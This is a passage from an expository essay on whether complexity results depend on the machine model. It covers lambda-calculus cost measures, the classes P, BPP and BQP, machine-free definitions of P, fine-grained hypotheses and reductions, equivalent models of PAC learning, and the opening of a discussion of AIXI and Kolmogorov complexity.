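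Dal Lago and Martini's solution was to count each beta step as the number of symbols it adds to the term, with a minimum of one, and to add the length of the original term to the total. They proved that this measure is reasonable for call-by-value evaluation, which fully evaluates an argument before passing it to a function. Like logarithmic cost on a RAM, it gives a computation with an exponentially long result an exponentially long running time. They could also have defined a term's running time as the time a Turing machine takes to evaluate it, but then nobody could work out the running time from the term itself.

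Accattoli and Dal Lago later proved that counting steps is a reasonable measure of time after all, if the steps follow the standard leftmost-outermost order. The simulating machine stores the result of the 40 steps as a chain of short definitions ("yaa, where a is ybb, where b is ycc", and so on) instead of writing out the copies. It expands a definition only when doing so helps produce a later beta step, which it can check in polynomial time. The number of beta steps is then polynomially related to the time on a Turing machine. The other direction was easier, since the calculus can simulate a Turing machine with only linear overhead.

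In the lambda calculus, terms grow long because they contain repeated copies, and a simulator can store one copy in place of all of them until the computation has to use one. No similar remedy is known for the RAM with unit-cost multiplication, whose long numbers can have different information in every digit.

Whether the lambda calculus is reasonable depends on how we count its steps. Jean-Jacques Lévy's parallel strategy carries out related beta steps together, but counting each group as one step does not give a reasonable measure of time. Accattoli and Dal Lago report that some terms finish in a polynomial number of these parallel steps, although the time actually needed to evaluate them grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

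### Space in the lambda calculus

Accattoli and Dal Lago's theorem covers only the weak form of the thesis. For the strong form, the natural measure of space is the size of the largest term in the computation. *The Weak Call-By-Value λ-Calculus is Reasonable for Both Time and Space* (Forster, Kunze and Roth, 2019) proves that this measure and the number of beta steps together satisfy the strong form for one version of call-by-value evaluation.

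Two ways of simulating the calculus on a Turing machine each fail on some terms. If the machine carries out every substitution literally, it needs only a constant factor more space than the term, but it may take exponential time when the term grows exponentially. If it stores pointers to shared parts, it takes polynomial time but may use too much space. A computation with 3n beta steps can need 3n entries in memory, and the address of each entry takes about log n bits. The total is on the order of n log n bits, even if the term never has more than about n symbols.

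Forster and colleagues combined simulation by literal substitution with simulation by pointers. For each k = 1, 2, 3, …, the machine simulates the first k steps by substitution. If the term becomes large enough to leave room for the pointers, the machine stops and repeats the k steps with pointers. This works because a term that grows this large already uses a lot of space by the calculus's own measure, so the pointers fit within a constant factor of that space. Restarting for each k increases the time by only a polynomial factor.

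Under these measures, a computation can use exponentially more space than time, which is impossible on a Turing machine because it needs at least one step to reach each new cell. The theorem still holds because it only covers functions that return "true" or "false", with at least linear time and space. For such a function, we can translate a term that grows exponentially into a Turing machine and back to get another term that computes the same answers in polynomial space.

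### Machines that guess

A nondeterministic Turing machine can have several moves for the same state and symbol, and it accepts an input if at least one sequence of choices leads to "yes". To test whether some combination of values makes a logical formula true, the machine chooses a value for each variable and checks the formula, which takes polynomial time. NP is the class of problems these machines can decide in polynomial time. As van Emde Boas recounts, Turing considered machines with a choice of moves in 1936 but left the choice to an external operator, and theorists accepted nondeterminism only in the 1950s.

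The fastest known general simulation of a nondeterministic machine on an ordinary Turing machine takes exponential time, roughly the time needed to try every sequence of choices. With two options at each of 50 steps, there are about 10^15 sequences. If nondeterministic machines were reasonable, the invariance thesis would imply a polynomial-time simulation, and P would equal NP. Whether P equals NP is the best-known open problem in the field.

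Ladha and colleagues argue that proving that nondeterministic machines are unreasonable would also show that P and NP differ. They call a machine reasonable if the number of steps it takes is polynomially related to the time a physical machine would need for the same task. Nobody can build a machine that always guesses right, but that alone doesn't make nondeterministic machines unreasonable by this standard. If P equals NP, an ordinary computer could do the same work in polynomial time by some other method, so nondeterministic machines would count as reasonable.

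### Machines that toss coins

Randomised machines raise the same difficulty. BPP is the class of decision problems that a coin-tossing machine can solve in polynomial time with at least a two-thirds chance of being right on every input. Running the machine 101 times and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error to below half a percent. An ordinary machine can get the same answer by going through every possible sequence of tosses, but that takes exponential time. Most theorists think a polynomial method always exists, but nobody has proved it.

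Primality testing used to be a strong reason to think that tossing coins lets machines solve more problems in polynomial time. Michael Rabin had a randomised polynomial-time test, while Gary Miller's deterministic version depended on an unproved extension of the Riemann hypothesis. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena later found a deterministic polynomial-time test without that assumption. Impagliazzo and Wigderson had already proved that P equals BPP if certain problems solvable in exponential time require circuits of exponential size. Most theorists find this condition plausible, and Ladha and colleagues report that an overwhelming number now believe that P equals BPP. Nobody has yet proved this, but if it is true, coin-tossing machines are reasonable.

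### Quantum computers

A quantum computer works on qubits, which can be in combinations of the states 0 and 1. BQP is the class of decision problems that it can solve in polynomial time with a high probability of being correct. BQP contains BPP and is contained in PSPACE. Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer can factor numbers in polynomial time, which nobody knows how to do on an ordinary machine. The best known general simulation of a quantum computer on a Turing machine takes exponential time.

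For quantum computers, the open question is whether P equals BQP, and either answer would settle another open problem. A proof that they are equal would show that P also equals BPP, which lies between them. A proof that they differ would show that P differs from PSPACE, which contains BQP.

People also disagree about the physics. Ladha and colleagues describe how Leonid Levin takes the extended Church–Turing thesis as a reason to believe that nobody can build a quantum computer. Gil Kalai instead argues on other grounds that quantum computers can't be built, and takes this as support for the thesis.

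Cuffaro (2021), in *The Philosophy of Quantum Computing*, accepts that quantum computers are physically possible and thinks that this doesn't undermine complexity theory. He distinguishes the invariance thesis from what he calls the universality thesis, that a coin-tossing Turing machine can efficiently solve any problem that any reasonable machine can. If quantum computers are more powerful than coin-tossing Turing machines, both theses are false. Cuffaro doesn't regard the loss of universality as serious, because that thesis singles out one machine. He keeps invariance, but as a rule that researchers should look for groups of machines that can simulate one another efficiently.

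Quantum computers form such a group. One design is a quantum version of the Turing machine, another is a circuit of quantum gates, and others prepare a large entangled state or change a physical system slowly. These designs can all simulate one another with polynomial overhead. On Cuffaro's reading, there are therefore two classes of reasonable machines, classical and quantum, and invariance holds within each. "Solvable in polynomial time" has a stable meaning once we specify the class, and we need physics to explain the difference between the two.

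However, machines can all solve the same problems in polynomial time without being reasonable. Van Emde Boas describes a "second machine class", whose members can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE in polynomial time. It includes Turing machines that branch into parallel copies and the RAM with multiplication that Hartmanis and Simon studied. These machines match one another in this respect as well as the classical ones do. Cuffaro excludes machines with unlimited parallel processing because no finite physical system could run them. This reason comes from physics and couldn't be found by comparing the machines with one another.

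### The circularity objection

Complexity theorists' working rule, as Ladha and colleagues describe it, is that a machine is reasonable if and only if somebody has proved that a deterministic Turing machine can simulate it with at most polynomial overhead. Theorists usually apply this rule rather than asking whether a machine is physically possible, which is a vague test.

Under this rule, no reasonable machine can solve more problems in polynomial time than a Turing machine can, because a machine that did would not count as reasonable. Ladha and colleagues conclude that the invariance thesis can't serve as independent evidence that P captures feasible computation. Theorists have to assume that P is the right class before they can decide which machines count as reasonable.

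The rule also excludes coin-tossing machines until somebody proves that P equals BPP, even though most theorists expect that to be true.

The objection doesn't affect the individual simulation results. Cook and Reckhow's theorem about RAMs and Turing machines holds whatever "reasonable" means. The lambda calculus could have failed the test, and it does fail if we measure time in Lévy's parallel steps. But the objection does mean we can't infer that every machine worth considering agrees on which problems take polynomial time just because these machines do.

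Ladha and colleagues also look for an argument that doesn't begin with a list of machines. One attempt adapts Robin Gandy's analysis of mechanical devices. Gandy assumed that a limited region of space can hold only finitely many distinguishable parts and that signals travel at a limited speed, so each part of a device can respond only to its surroundings. Suppose such a device has size at most f(n) and runs for at most f(n) steps. A Turing machine can update the whole device once in about f(n) steps, so the full simulation takes about f(n)² steps.

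Concluding that the simulation is feasible requires assuming that the square of a feasible bound is also feasible. Polynomials have this property, but so do quasi-polynomial bounds, which have the form 2^((log n)^c) and eventually outgrow every polynomial when c is greater than 1. The best known algorithm for deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from their labels has a bound of this kind. Gandy's principles therefore lead to a Turing machine with some time limit, but they don't determine what that limit is.

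### Starting from axioms about algorithms

Dershowitz and Falkovich (2012), in *A Formalization and Proof of the Extended Church-Turing Thesis*, replace the word "reasonable" with a definition of an algorithm. They adopt three postulates from Yuri Gurevich:

1. An algorithm moves from state to state, and each state determines the next one, if there is one.
2. A state is a mathematical structure, such as a set of objects with some functions on them, and the algorithm can't depend on what we call the objects.
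3. A fixed, finite list of expressions determines everything that changes in a step, so a single step can't depend on an unlimited amount of information.

They also require that the starting state contain nothing uncomputable, since an algorithm could otherwise begin with a table of answers to unsolvable problems.

They measure an algorithm by the number of basic operations it performs on the parts from which its data are built. A string, for example, is built one symbol at a time. An algorithm may use decimal multiplication as a single instruction, but the count includes all the operations on digits that the multiplication takes.

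The proof represents the data as a graph in which equal parts appear only once, much as the simulation of the lambda calculus shares copies. For example, f(c, c) takes up two nodes, one for f and one for c. Each step of the algorithm adds at most a constant amount to the graph, so after T steps on an input of size n, the graph's size is at most proportional to n + T. A RAM can carry out each step in time proportional to the size of the graph, so T steps take about nT + T² time, plus about n to set up the input. A Turing machine can then simulate the RAM with at most a polynomial slowdown.

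This answers part of the circularity objection, because the postulates mention neither Turing machines nor polynomials, and the polynomial overhead is a theorem. But Dershowitz and Falkovich restrict the theorem to sequential, deterministic algorithms that don't interact with anything while running. That excludes guessing, coin tosses, parallel processing and quantum computation, the cases theorists argue about. The rule for counting steps also remains a choice. Someone who counted every multiplication as one step could accept all three postulates and still reject the conclusion.

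### Cobham's definition of P without a machine

We can also try to define polynomial time without any machine and see whether we get the same class. Cobham did this in his 1965 paper. He started from a few simple functions and gave rules for building new ones.

Primitive recursion is the usual rule for defining a function by repetition. It gives the function's value at 0 and a way to get from the value at n to the value at n + 1. The factorial is an example, since 0! = 1 and (n + 1)! = (n + 1) × n!. Computing f(n) this way takes n rounds. If n has 100 digits, that is at least 10^99 rounds, so primitive recursion takes far more than polynomial time.

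Cobham's rule is called bounded recursion on notation. Ladha and colleagues present its modern binary form, which restricts primitive recursion in two ways.

The first restriction is that the recursion runs over the digits of a number instead of counting up to it. If y is a binary number, y0 and y1 are y with a 0 or a 1 added at the end. A definition gives f(0) and rules for computing f(y0) and f(y1) from y and f(y). For example, f counts the ones in a binary number if f(0) = 0, f(y0) = f(y) and f(y1) = f(y) + 1. Since 34 is 100010 in binary, computing f(34) takes six rounds instead of 34.

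The second restriction is that the new function must be bounded by a function the rules have already produced, so the starting functions have to include one that grows fast enough for the scheme to be useful. Cobham's scheme includes the smash function, x # y = 2^(|x|·|y|), where |x| is the number of binary digits in x. If x and y have 10 digits each, x # y has 101. Smash roughly multiplies lengths, so applying it repeatedly gives numbers of any polynomial length, but none longer.

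These rules produce exactly the functions that a Turing machine can compute in polynomial time. Every function they produce takes polynomial time to compute, because a recursion takes at most as many rounds as its input has digits and every intermediate value has polynomial length. Conversely, suppose that a Turing machine runs for n³ steps. A simple function gives the machine's configuration after one more step. Smash can produce a number with at least n³ digits, and a recursion over those digits applies the one-step function enough times to complete the run.

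### Dropping one of the restrictions

Without the bound on size, we could define a function f with f(0) = 1, where f(y0) and f(y1) are both f(y) written twice in a row. Each digit of the input doubles the length of the output, so an input of 40 digits gives an output of more than 10^12 digits. A second recursion over the digits of that output would run for more than 10^12 rounds. Repeated squaring causes the same problem on a RAM.

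Suppose we keep the bound on size but run one round for each number up to y instead of one for each digit of y. All the values stay short, but a y with 40 binary digits allows about 10^12 rounds. That is enough for brute-force search, such as testing whether a number is prime by trying every possible divisor.

The yes-or-no problems in this second class are exactly those in PSPACE. A Turing machine with polynomial memory has at most exponentially many configurations, and smash produces numbers large enough to count through all of them, so the rules can reproduce any computation that uses polynomial memory. Conversely, a Turing machine can carry out such a recursion one round at a time in polynomial memory, because every value is short.

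### Removing the explicit bound

Cobham's definition mentions no machine, but it builds in polynomial growth through one of its starting functions, smash. A faster-growing starting function would have given a larger class. This weakens the definition as an answer to the circularity objection.

In 1992, Stephen Bellantoni and Cook found a version that needs neither smash nor an explicit bound. As Ladha and colleagues explain, their functions have two kinds of arguments: normal arguments, which can control how many rounds a recursion takes, and safe arguments, which can only supply data. The result of an earlier round is always safe, and nothing that depends on a safe argument can go into a normal position.

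This stops the doubling. Joining two strings takes a recursion over the digits of one of them, and that string has to be normal. The doubling function would have to join f(y) to itself, but f(y) comes from an earlier round and is therefore safe. The rules still allow a function to add a copy of the original input x to its result once for every digit of y, which gives a string of length |x|·|y|, the kind of growth that smash provides. The rules now keep growth polynomial without an explicit size limit, and the functions are again exactly those computable in polynomial time.

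### P as a logical language

In 1982, Neil Immerman and Moshe Vardi characterised P in terms of logic. The inputs are finite structures such as graphs, and each problem is a property that a formula can express, such as "every point has a link to another point". Ordinary first-order formulas can't express that some route, however long, connects two points, because they have no way to repeat a step as often as necessary.

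A least fixed point adds the repetition. To find every pair of points with a route between them, we start with a list of all pairs of linked points. Whenever the list contains (x, y) and there is a link from y to z, we add (x, z), and we stop when there is nothing left to add. A graph with n points has at most n² pairs, so the process ends within n² rounds. Other formulas may build lists of triples or longer groups, but for a fixed formula the number of rounds is still at most polynomial in n. Every property these formulas can express is therefore in P.

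The converse, that they can express every property in P, holds only if the points come in an order. The proof needs the order because it has to describe a Turing machine's computation, and the machine reads its input from first symbol to last. Without an order, they can't express some very easy properties, such as whether the number n of points is even when the points have no links. A Turing machine can count the points. A formula can't distinguish one point from another and can only use which points are equal, so it gives the same answer for every large enough n.

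If the points are ordered, it is easy to express whether their number n is even. The first point is in an odd position, and so is every point two places after one in an odd position. The number n is even if the last point is not in an odd position.

So this definition also depends partly on the machine. Writing a graph on a tape puts its points in an order that the graph itself doesn't have.

### What this shows about P and about feasibility

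Register machines, substitution in the lambda calculus, Bellantoni and Cook's rules, and Immerman and Vardi's formulas all give the same class P as Turing machines, so P clearly does not depend on Turing's tape.

Having a definition without machines doesn't show that P is the class of feasible problems. PSPACE has one too, which we get by dropping the requirement in Cobham's rules that recursion go digit by digit, and it has its own group of machines that agree on it, called the second machine class. Hardly anyone thinks that every problem in PSPACE is feasible, so a class can be as robust as P without matching what people can compute in practice. The definitions without machines also don't settle whether coin-flipping machines or quantum computers count as reasonable, since nobody knows whether BPP or BQP is larger than P.

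Linear programming shows that a polynomial-time algorithm can be less useful in practice than one that takes exponential time in the worst case. The problem is to find the best value of a quantity under linear constraints, such as the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional needs. George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 takes exponential time in the worst case, but it usually finishes quickly on problems that come up in practice. Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method, the first to run in polynomial time, was too slow to be useful.

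Ladha and colleagues defend P by pointing to how much early polynomial-time methods were later improved. The ellipsoid method's bound grew as n⁴, ignoring a factor for the length of the numbers, and later methods lowered the exponent to 3.5, then 2.5 and eventually about 2.38. The bound for factoring polynomials fell from n⁸ to about n³. They argue that finding any polynomial-time method for a problem usually takes a new idea, and that improving it is easier. Some problems provably need a very high power of n, but theorists constructed them for that purpose.

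This is evidence about the problems people have chosen to study, and Ladha and colleagues call the pattern a social phenomenon. It also depends on what people need. Researchers in property testing look for algorithms that examine only a small part of the input, and for them even reading all of it once, which takes linear time, is infeasible.

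## Which results carry over between machines, and how they accumulate

### Programs on one machine, hardness proofs on another

People who design algorithms rarely mention Turing machines. They describe a method in pseudocode, an informal mix of English and programming language, and count its steps. This pseudocode decides whether a network has a route from A to B:

```
mark A and put it on the list
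while the list is not empty:
    take a point x off the list
    for each point y linked to x:
        if y has no mark, mark y and put it on the list
answer "yes" if B has a mark, otherwise "no"
```

Each point joins the list at most once, so the program looks at each link at most twice. A network with n points has at most about n²/2 links, which gives about n² steps. The only numbers involved are the names of points, which have about log n digits each. By Cook and Reckhow's simulation, a multitape Turing machine can do the same in roughly n⁴ steps, apart from logarithmic factors. This proves the problem is in P without anyone having to construct that machine.

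*Pimp my fixpoint* (2026), a paper on infinite patterns of symbols, relies on this openly. It notes that a compiler can turn a polynomial-time program in a language like C into a RAM program that is slower by only a constant factor, and invites readers to think about running times as they would in their favourite programming language. Authors still have to check that the numbers stay short, since a line such as "x ← x²" inside a loop squares a number repeatedly.

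Proofs that a problem is hard also carry over, so a proof about Turing machines limits ordinary programs too. Cook recounts that Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer proved in 1972 that a Turing machine needs exponential time to decide whether two patterns describe the same set of strings, if the patterns may use a symbol for "twice in a row". Suppose some inputs take at least 2^200 steps on a multitape machine. A multitape machine can simulate a RAM program that runs in time T in about T² steps, so a RAM program needs at least about 2^100 steps to solve those inputs.

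### Reductions

A polynomial-time reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time method that turns any input for A into an input for B with the same answer. For example, let A be the problem of deciding whether a group contains k mutual strangers, and let B be the problem of deciding whether a group contains k people who all know one another. We can reduce A to B by going through every pair of people and swapping "know each other" with "don't know each other".

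Suppose a reduction from A to B takes n² steps and an algorithm solves B in m³ steps on inputs of length m. In n² steps, the reduction can write at most n² symbols, so m is at most n². Solving A therefore takes at most n² + (n²)³ = n² + n⁶ steps. For n = 100, the reduction takes 10,000 steps and the algorithm may take 10¹². If the reduction writes only 2n symbols, the total falls to n² + 8n³, or about 8 million.

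If problem A reduces to problem B, algorithms for B give algorithms for A, and evidence that A is hard is evidence that B is hard. Every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some combination of values makes a logical formula true. The proof writes a formula that describes a nondeterministic Turing machine's computation, which is fairly easy because each step changes only the cells under the heads. If satisfiability then reduces to a scheduling problem, a polynomial-time RAM program for scheduling would prove that P equals NP, even though the proof about satisfiability uses a Turing machine and the reduction to scheduling can be written in pseudocode.

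### Exact exponents and memory

In his lecture, Cook called the record of lower bounds for problems of moderate difficulty "appalling". Majumdar (2026), in *Pushdown Reachability Requires N² Time on Multitape Turing Machines*, presents a proof that no multitape machine can decide a certain problem from program analysis in O(N^(2−ε)) steps for any ε above 0, where N is the size of the input. The problem is to decide whether a program whose procedures call one another and return to their callers can get from one point to another. The best known methods take roughly N³ steps.

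This proof, which appeared in November 2026, implies almost nothing about running times on a RAM, because simulating a RAM on a multitape machine can roughly square the running time. If a RAM solved the problem in time T, a multitape machine could solve it in about T², which the proof shows must be at least about N². So T must be at least about N, which is already obvious because the program has to read its input.

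Majumdar also wanted to extend the bound to several related problems, which earlier papers had shown to be equivalent to this one up to logarithmic factors. Those papers had used RAMs, so Majumdar checked their reductions and found that they also work on multitape machines. This check would not have been necessary for a claim about membership in P.

Constant factors are even less stable, since the speed-up theorem removes them without leaving the multitape machine. Memory alone is more stable, because the usual machines can simulate one another with only a constant-factor increase in memory. Bounds on time and memory together depend more on the machine. Cook describes Cobham's theorem that if a Turing machine with one input head recognizes palindromes, the number of steps multiplied by the number of work cells must grow at least as fast as n², where n is the input length. For an input of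 length one million, a machine with about 400 work cells needs around 2.5 billion steps, up to a constant factor. If the machine has a second input head, 2 million steps and a fixed amount of memory are enough. Allan Borodin and Cook later proved a similar bound for sorting that holds even if the machine can jump to any part of its input.

### Saving memory on a tape

A machine that runs for t steps can use at most about t cells of memory. In 1975, John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant showed that O(t/log t) cells are enough to simulate any multitape machine that runs for t steps. In *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, Ryan Williams lowered this to O(√(t log t)). For t = 10^12, ignoring constants, the older bound is about 25 billion cells and the new one about 6 million. The simulation uses less memory but takes more time, because it recomputes many intermediate results instead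 of storing them.

Williams divides the computation into blocks of b steps. To simulate one block, the simulator needs the state at the end of the previous block and the contents of a few stretches of tape, as earlier blocks left them. Those blocks depend on still earlier ones, which gives a tree with the last block at the root, about t/b levels, and about b bits to compute at each node.

The obvious way to evaluate the tree stores about b bits for every level, which adds up to t bits and saves nothing. James Cook and Ian Mertz had found a method that reuses memory already holding other values and needs only about b + (t/b) log t bits. The first term grows with b while the second shrinks, so they balance when b is about √(t log t), which gives the bound.

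The proof depends on how a tape head moves. In b steps, a head can visit only cells close to one another, so each block of b steps depends on only a few earlier blocks. But in the same number of steps, a RAM program can read b registers that it last changed in b different blocks. Williams explains that recording which blocks depend on which may then take more memory than the method is meant to save.

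Simulating the RAM on a Turing machine first doesn't help, because T steps of a RAM with logarithmic cost take about T² steps on tapes. Williams's result then gives a space bound of √(T² log T²), which is more than T.

The method extends to RAMs that use their registers in a predictable order, meaning that a machine with little memory can calculate which registers step i will use. The memory needed then grows by a factor of at most a power of log t. The extension to general RAMs was still open in 2025, when *you need much less memory than time* discussed the result in Communications of the ACM. Other researchers have extended the older O(t/log t) simulation to essentially all the common machines, including general RAMs.

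The bound differs for other models. For machines whose tapes are two-dimensional grids, Williams gets O((t log t)^(2/3)). For circuits with s gates, converting the circuit into a Turing machine computation and applying Williams's theorem gives √s · (log s)^(3/2). *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation* (2025) works with the circuit directly and gets √(s log s). *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (2026) notes that Williams's argument doesn't apply to bounded-error or quantum machines, and proves for these machines the weaker bound in its title.

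### The word RAM as a convention

Fine-grained complexity studies exact exponents, for example whether a problem with an n² algorithm can be solved in n^1.9 steps. A simulation that squares the time would make this question meaningless, so researchers have agreed on one machine, the word RAM, which is a unit-cost RAM whose registers hold only O(log n) bits.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) states the field's three central hypotheses for this machine. The first is that 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether three of n integers add up to zero, takes n^(2−o(1)) steps, so no algorithm lowers the exponent 2 by any fixed amount. The second is that finding the shortest distance between every pair of n points in a network takes n^(3−o(1)) steps. The third, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), is that testing whether a formula with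 n variables can be made true takes more than (2−ε)^n steps for every fixed ε above 0.

There are several versions of the word RAM. *Constant Time with Minimal Preprocessing, a Robust and Extensive Complexity Class* notes that some authors choose the word length separately, while others allow any number polynomial in the input size, which also lets a program use polynomially many registers. But Cook judged that the leading random-access machines differ in time by only a logarithmic factor, and factors of that size don't affect the hypotheses. So the convention covers a family of machines across which exponents are fairly stable, and it excludes tape machines.

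Fine-grained reductions show how much a faster algorithm for one problem would speed up another. For example, an algorithm for 3SUM that takes n^(2−ε) steps gives an algorithm for a problem about matching entries in three sequences, with a running time whose exponent is 3/2 − ε/(8−2ε), ignoring logarithmic factors. Researchers linked dozens of problems in this way and treated the links as evidence that all of them were hard.

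In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams reported that 3SUM can be solved in O(n^1.9992) steps and shortest distances in O(n^2.9995), using an algorithm found by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. For n = 10^12, the saving on 3SUM is about 2 percent, ignoring constant factors, but it refutes the 3SUM hypothesis. Claude also checked the main results with the proof assistant Lean. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gives a different algorithm that also beats n².

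The reductions are still correct, and many of them now provide faster algorithms. With ε = 0.0008, the exponent for the problem about three sequences falls from 1.5 to about 1.4999. If a reduction goes only from 3SUM to another problem, it no longer gives us a reason to think the other problem is hard, and it doesn't provide a faster algorithm for it. One such problem is deciding whether any three of n points in the plane lie on a line, and nobody knows whether it can be solved with an exponent below 2.

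### Hypotheses that survive a change of machine

The older Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, holds that for some ε above 0, no algorithm can test formulas with n variables and three per clause in 2^(εn) steps. Later in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm that takes 2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))) steps. If they are right, ETH is false, and so is SETH. *Precedence Constraint Scheduling on a Fixed Number of Machines* (2026) cautions that the most far-reaching of the recent claims have not yet been independently verified in full. The improvement also appears slowly as n grows, and for a million variables, ignoring the constant, the exponent is still about 970,000.

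Hundreds of lower bounds assumed ETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of them still hold in a slightly weaker form under the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. SH rules out algorithms that solve satisfiability in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, such as 2^(L^0.9), where L is the length of the formula. The new algorithms are slower than that for long enough formulas, so they don't contradict SH.

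Suppose a reduction turns a formula of size s into an input of size s² for another problem. If an algorithm solved that problem in 2^(L^0.45) steps on inputs of length L, it would test the formula in 2^(s^0.9) steps, plus the time for the reduction. SH rules out an algorithm this fast. A reduction with output of size s³ likewise rules out exponents of L above 0 and below 1/3. When we compose two reductions, the powers multiply. Brunner and colleagues use a reduction that squares the size, followed by one that increases it by a constant factor, so the combined output size still grows as s².

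ETH and SH don't depend on the choice between a RAM and a Turing machine. Squaring a running time of 2^(εn) gives 2^(2εn), so an algorithm for every ε on one machine still gives an algorithm for every ε on the other. Squaring 2^(L^0.9) gives 2^(2·L^0.9), which is less than 2^(L^0.91) for long enough inputs. SETH does depend on the machine, because squaring 1.9^n gives 3.61^n, which is worse than trying all 2^n combinations. A hypothesis can be independent of the machine and still be false, as ETH apparently is.

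ETH also doesn't make every reduction precise enough for this purpose. Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, wanted to use the new algorithms to simulate any nondeterministic multitape machine running for t steps. The best known reduction to satisfiability produces O(t log t) variables, and the extra logarithmic factor outweighs the algorithms' speedup. If log t is 100, the combined method takes about 2^(10t) steps, ignoring constants in the exponent, compared with 2^t for trying every sequence of choices.

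They fixed this by dividing the computation into blocks and writing a separate set of constraints for each possible pattern of head movements between blocks. Together with a stronger form of the new algorithms, this gives about 2^(t/10). Older results already gave 2^(O(√t)) on one-tape machines.

Researchers can sometimes also base a result on a different conjecture. A method that took n^(k−ε) steps to find k points that together are next to all the others in a network would have refuted SETH. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, notes that it would also refute a separate, still-open conjecture about lists of zero-one vectors.

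### Did invariance make the theory cumulative?

Cook's 1982 lecture is good evidence that invariance helped results accumulate. Theorists still had no agreed definition of a computational step, which could have left them with a separate theory for each machine, but Cook found that the competing models were "not wildly different". He could put methods for multiplying numbers, matching points in networks and testing whether numbers are prime in one list, and state their time bounds for multitape Turing machines or any reasonable RAM, apart from noted exceptions.

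Computability theory, which asks what machines can compute with unlimited time, has had its own invariance since the 1930s, when Turing machines, the lambda calculus and recursive functions were shown to define the same computable functions. Mathematicians could then call a problem unsolvable without naming a machine, but they still needed reductions to use one problem's unsolvability to prove another's. The equivalence also didn't help them distinguish easy solvable problems from hard ones.

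The dates in complexity theory suggest that reductions mattered there as well. Cobham had observed by 1965 that P doesn't depend on the machine, but Cook reports that the field generally accepted P as the class of tractable problems only from the early 1970s. In 1971 Cook showed that satisfiability is as hard as any problem in NP, and in 1972 Karp used reductions to extend this to 21 problems. A researcher who couldn't find a fast algorithm for a problem could now try to prove that it was as hard as these, and each such proof linked another problem to the question of whether P equals NP. Since P gained acceptance at about the same time as reductions spread, we can't tell from the dates how much each contributed.

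Fine-grained complexity is stronger evidence that a field can build on earlier results without full invariance. Its exponents depend on using the word RAM, but a single algorithm for 3SUM and shortest distances improved many others through reductions that researchers had published over decades. These researchers needed a shared machine, reductions that preserve speedups, and problems that many people wanted to solve. Invariance mattered within the family of word RAMs, where changes of detail add little to the running time. For P, full invariance also lets researchers combine results without having agreed on a machine beforehand.

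### Equivalent definitions of learning

Computational learning theory also has equivalence theorems. In 1984, Leslie Valiant proposed a definition of learning from examples in polynomial time. The learner receives random examples from an unknown distribution, each labelled "yes" or "no" according to an unknown rule. It must find, with probability at least 1−δ, a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of future examples, in time polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

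Other researchers soon changed details of the definition. *Equivalence of Models for Polynomial Learnability* (Haussler, Kearns, Littlestone and Warmuth, 1991) gave conditions under which many of these versions make the same classes of rules learnable. This let researchers compare theorems based on different definitions.

One version lets the learner ask separately for "yes" examples and "no" examples, and requires a small error on each. A learner for the original definition can meet this requirement by tossing a coin to decide which type to request. If its rule is wrong on at most 5 percent of the resulting mixture, it is wrong on at most 10 percent of either type. Conversely, a learner for the two-type version can meet the original definition by sorting ordinary examples into the two types. If one type is too rare to collect enough of, the learner can always give the other answer and still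 make few errors.

Another version requires the learner to succeed only half the time. If such a learner is run ten times, with new examples each time, the chance that every run fails is 1 in 1,024. Testing the ten resulting rules on further examples then identifies a good one. This procedure increases the number of examples and the running time by only a polynomial factor. As with P, both versions therefore agree on what is learnable in polynomial time, although the exact number of examples needed can differ.

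These conversions may also need the learner to be free to choose the form of its answer. For example, "always no" solves the problem of rare examples only if the learner may return that rule. In 1988, Leonard Pitt and Valiant studied rules made of three alternatives, each requiring several conditions to be true at once. They showed that a learner can find an accurate rule in polynomial time if it may write its answer as a list of requirements, each satisfied by any one of up to three conditions. If it must use the same form as the original rule, no polynomial-time learner exists unless coin-tossing machines can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

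## Testing AIXI: does the choice of universal machine matter?

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised reward maximiser, depends on a universal Turing machine, a Turing machine that can run any other machine's program. Universal machines differ in how they encode programs, and a program that takes 50 bits on one may take 5,000 on another. AIXI assigns higher probability to environments with shorter programs, so the choice of machine affects its predictions before it has observed anything.

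Any universal machine can simulate any other, so translating programs between them is easy. It is harder to find out which claims about AIXI remain true when the machine changes. Kolmogorov complexity (a theory of description length) and Solomonoff induction (a theory of prediction) are simpler theories that also rely on a universal machine, and their main results do remain true.

### The shortest program for a string

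The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x on a universal machine U, written K_U(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a string of a thousand nines with a random thousand-digit number. A short program can print the nines with a loop, but a program that prints the random number has to contain essentially all its digits.

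By the invariance theorem, for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c for every string x. The proof uses the fact that V is universal, so some string q makes V interpret U's programs. If p is the shortest program that makes U print x, then q followed by p makes V print x. The length of this combined program is K_U(x) plus the length of q, so c can be the length of q, which doesn't depend on x. Exchanging U and V gives a bound in the other direction.

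If the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, a string with complexity 1,000,000 on U has complexity at most 1,001,000 on V. The theorem constrains the complexity of a single short string much less. For any string, there is a universal machine on which its complexity is 1, because that machine has the string built in. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a philosophical nuisance that arises only in contrived examples.

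### Prediction with a universal machine

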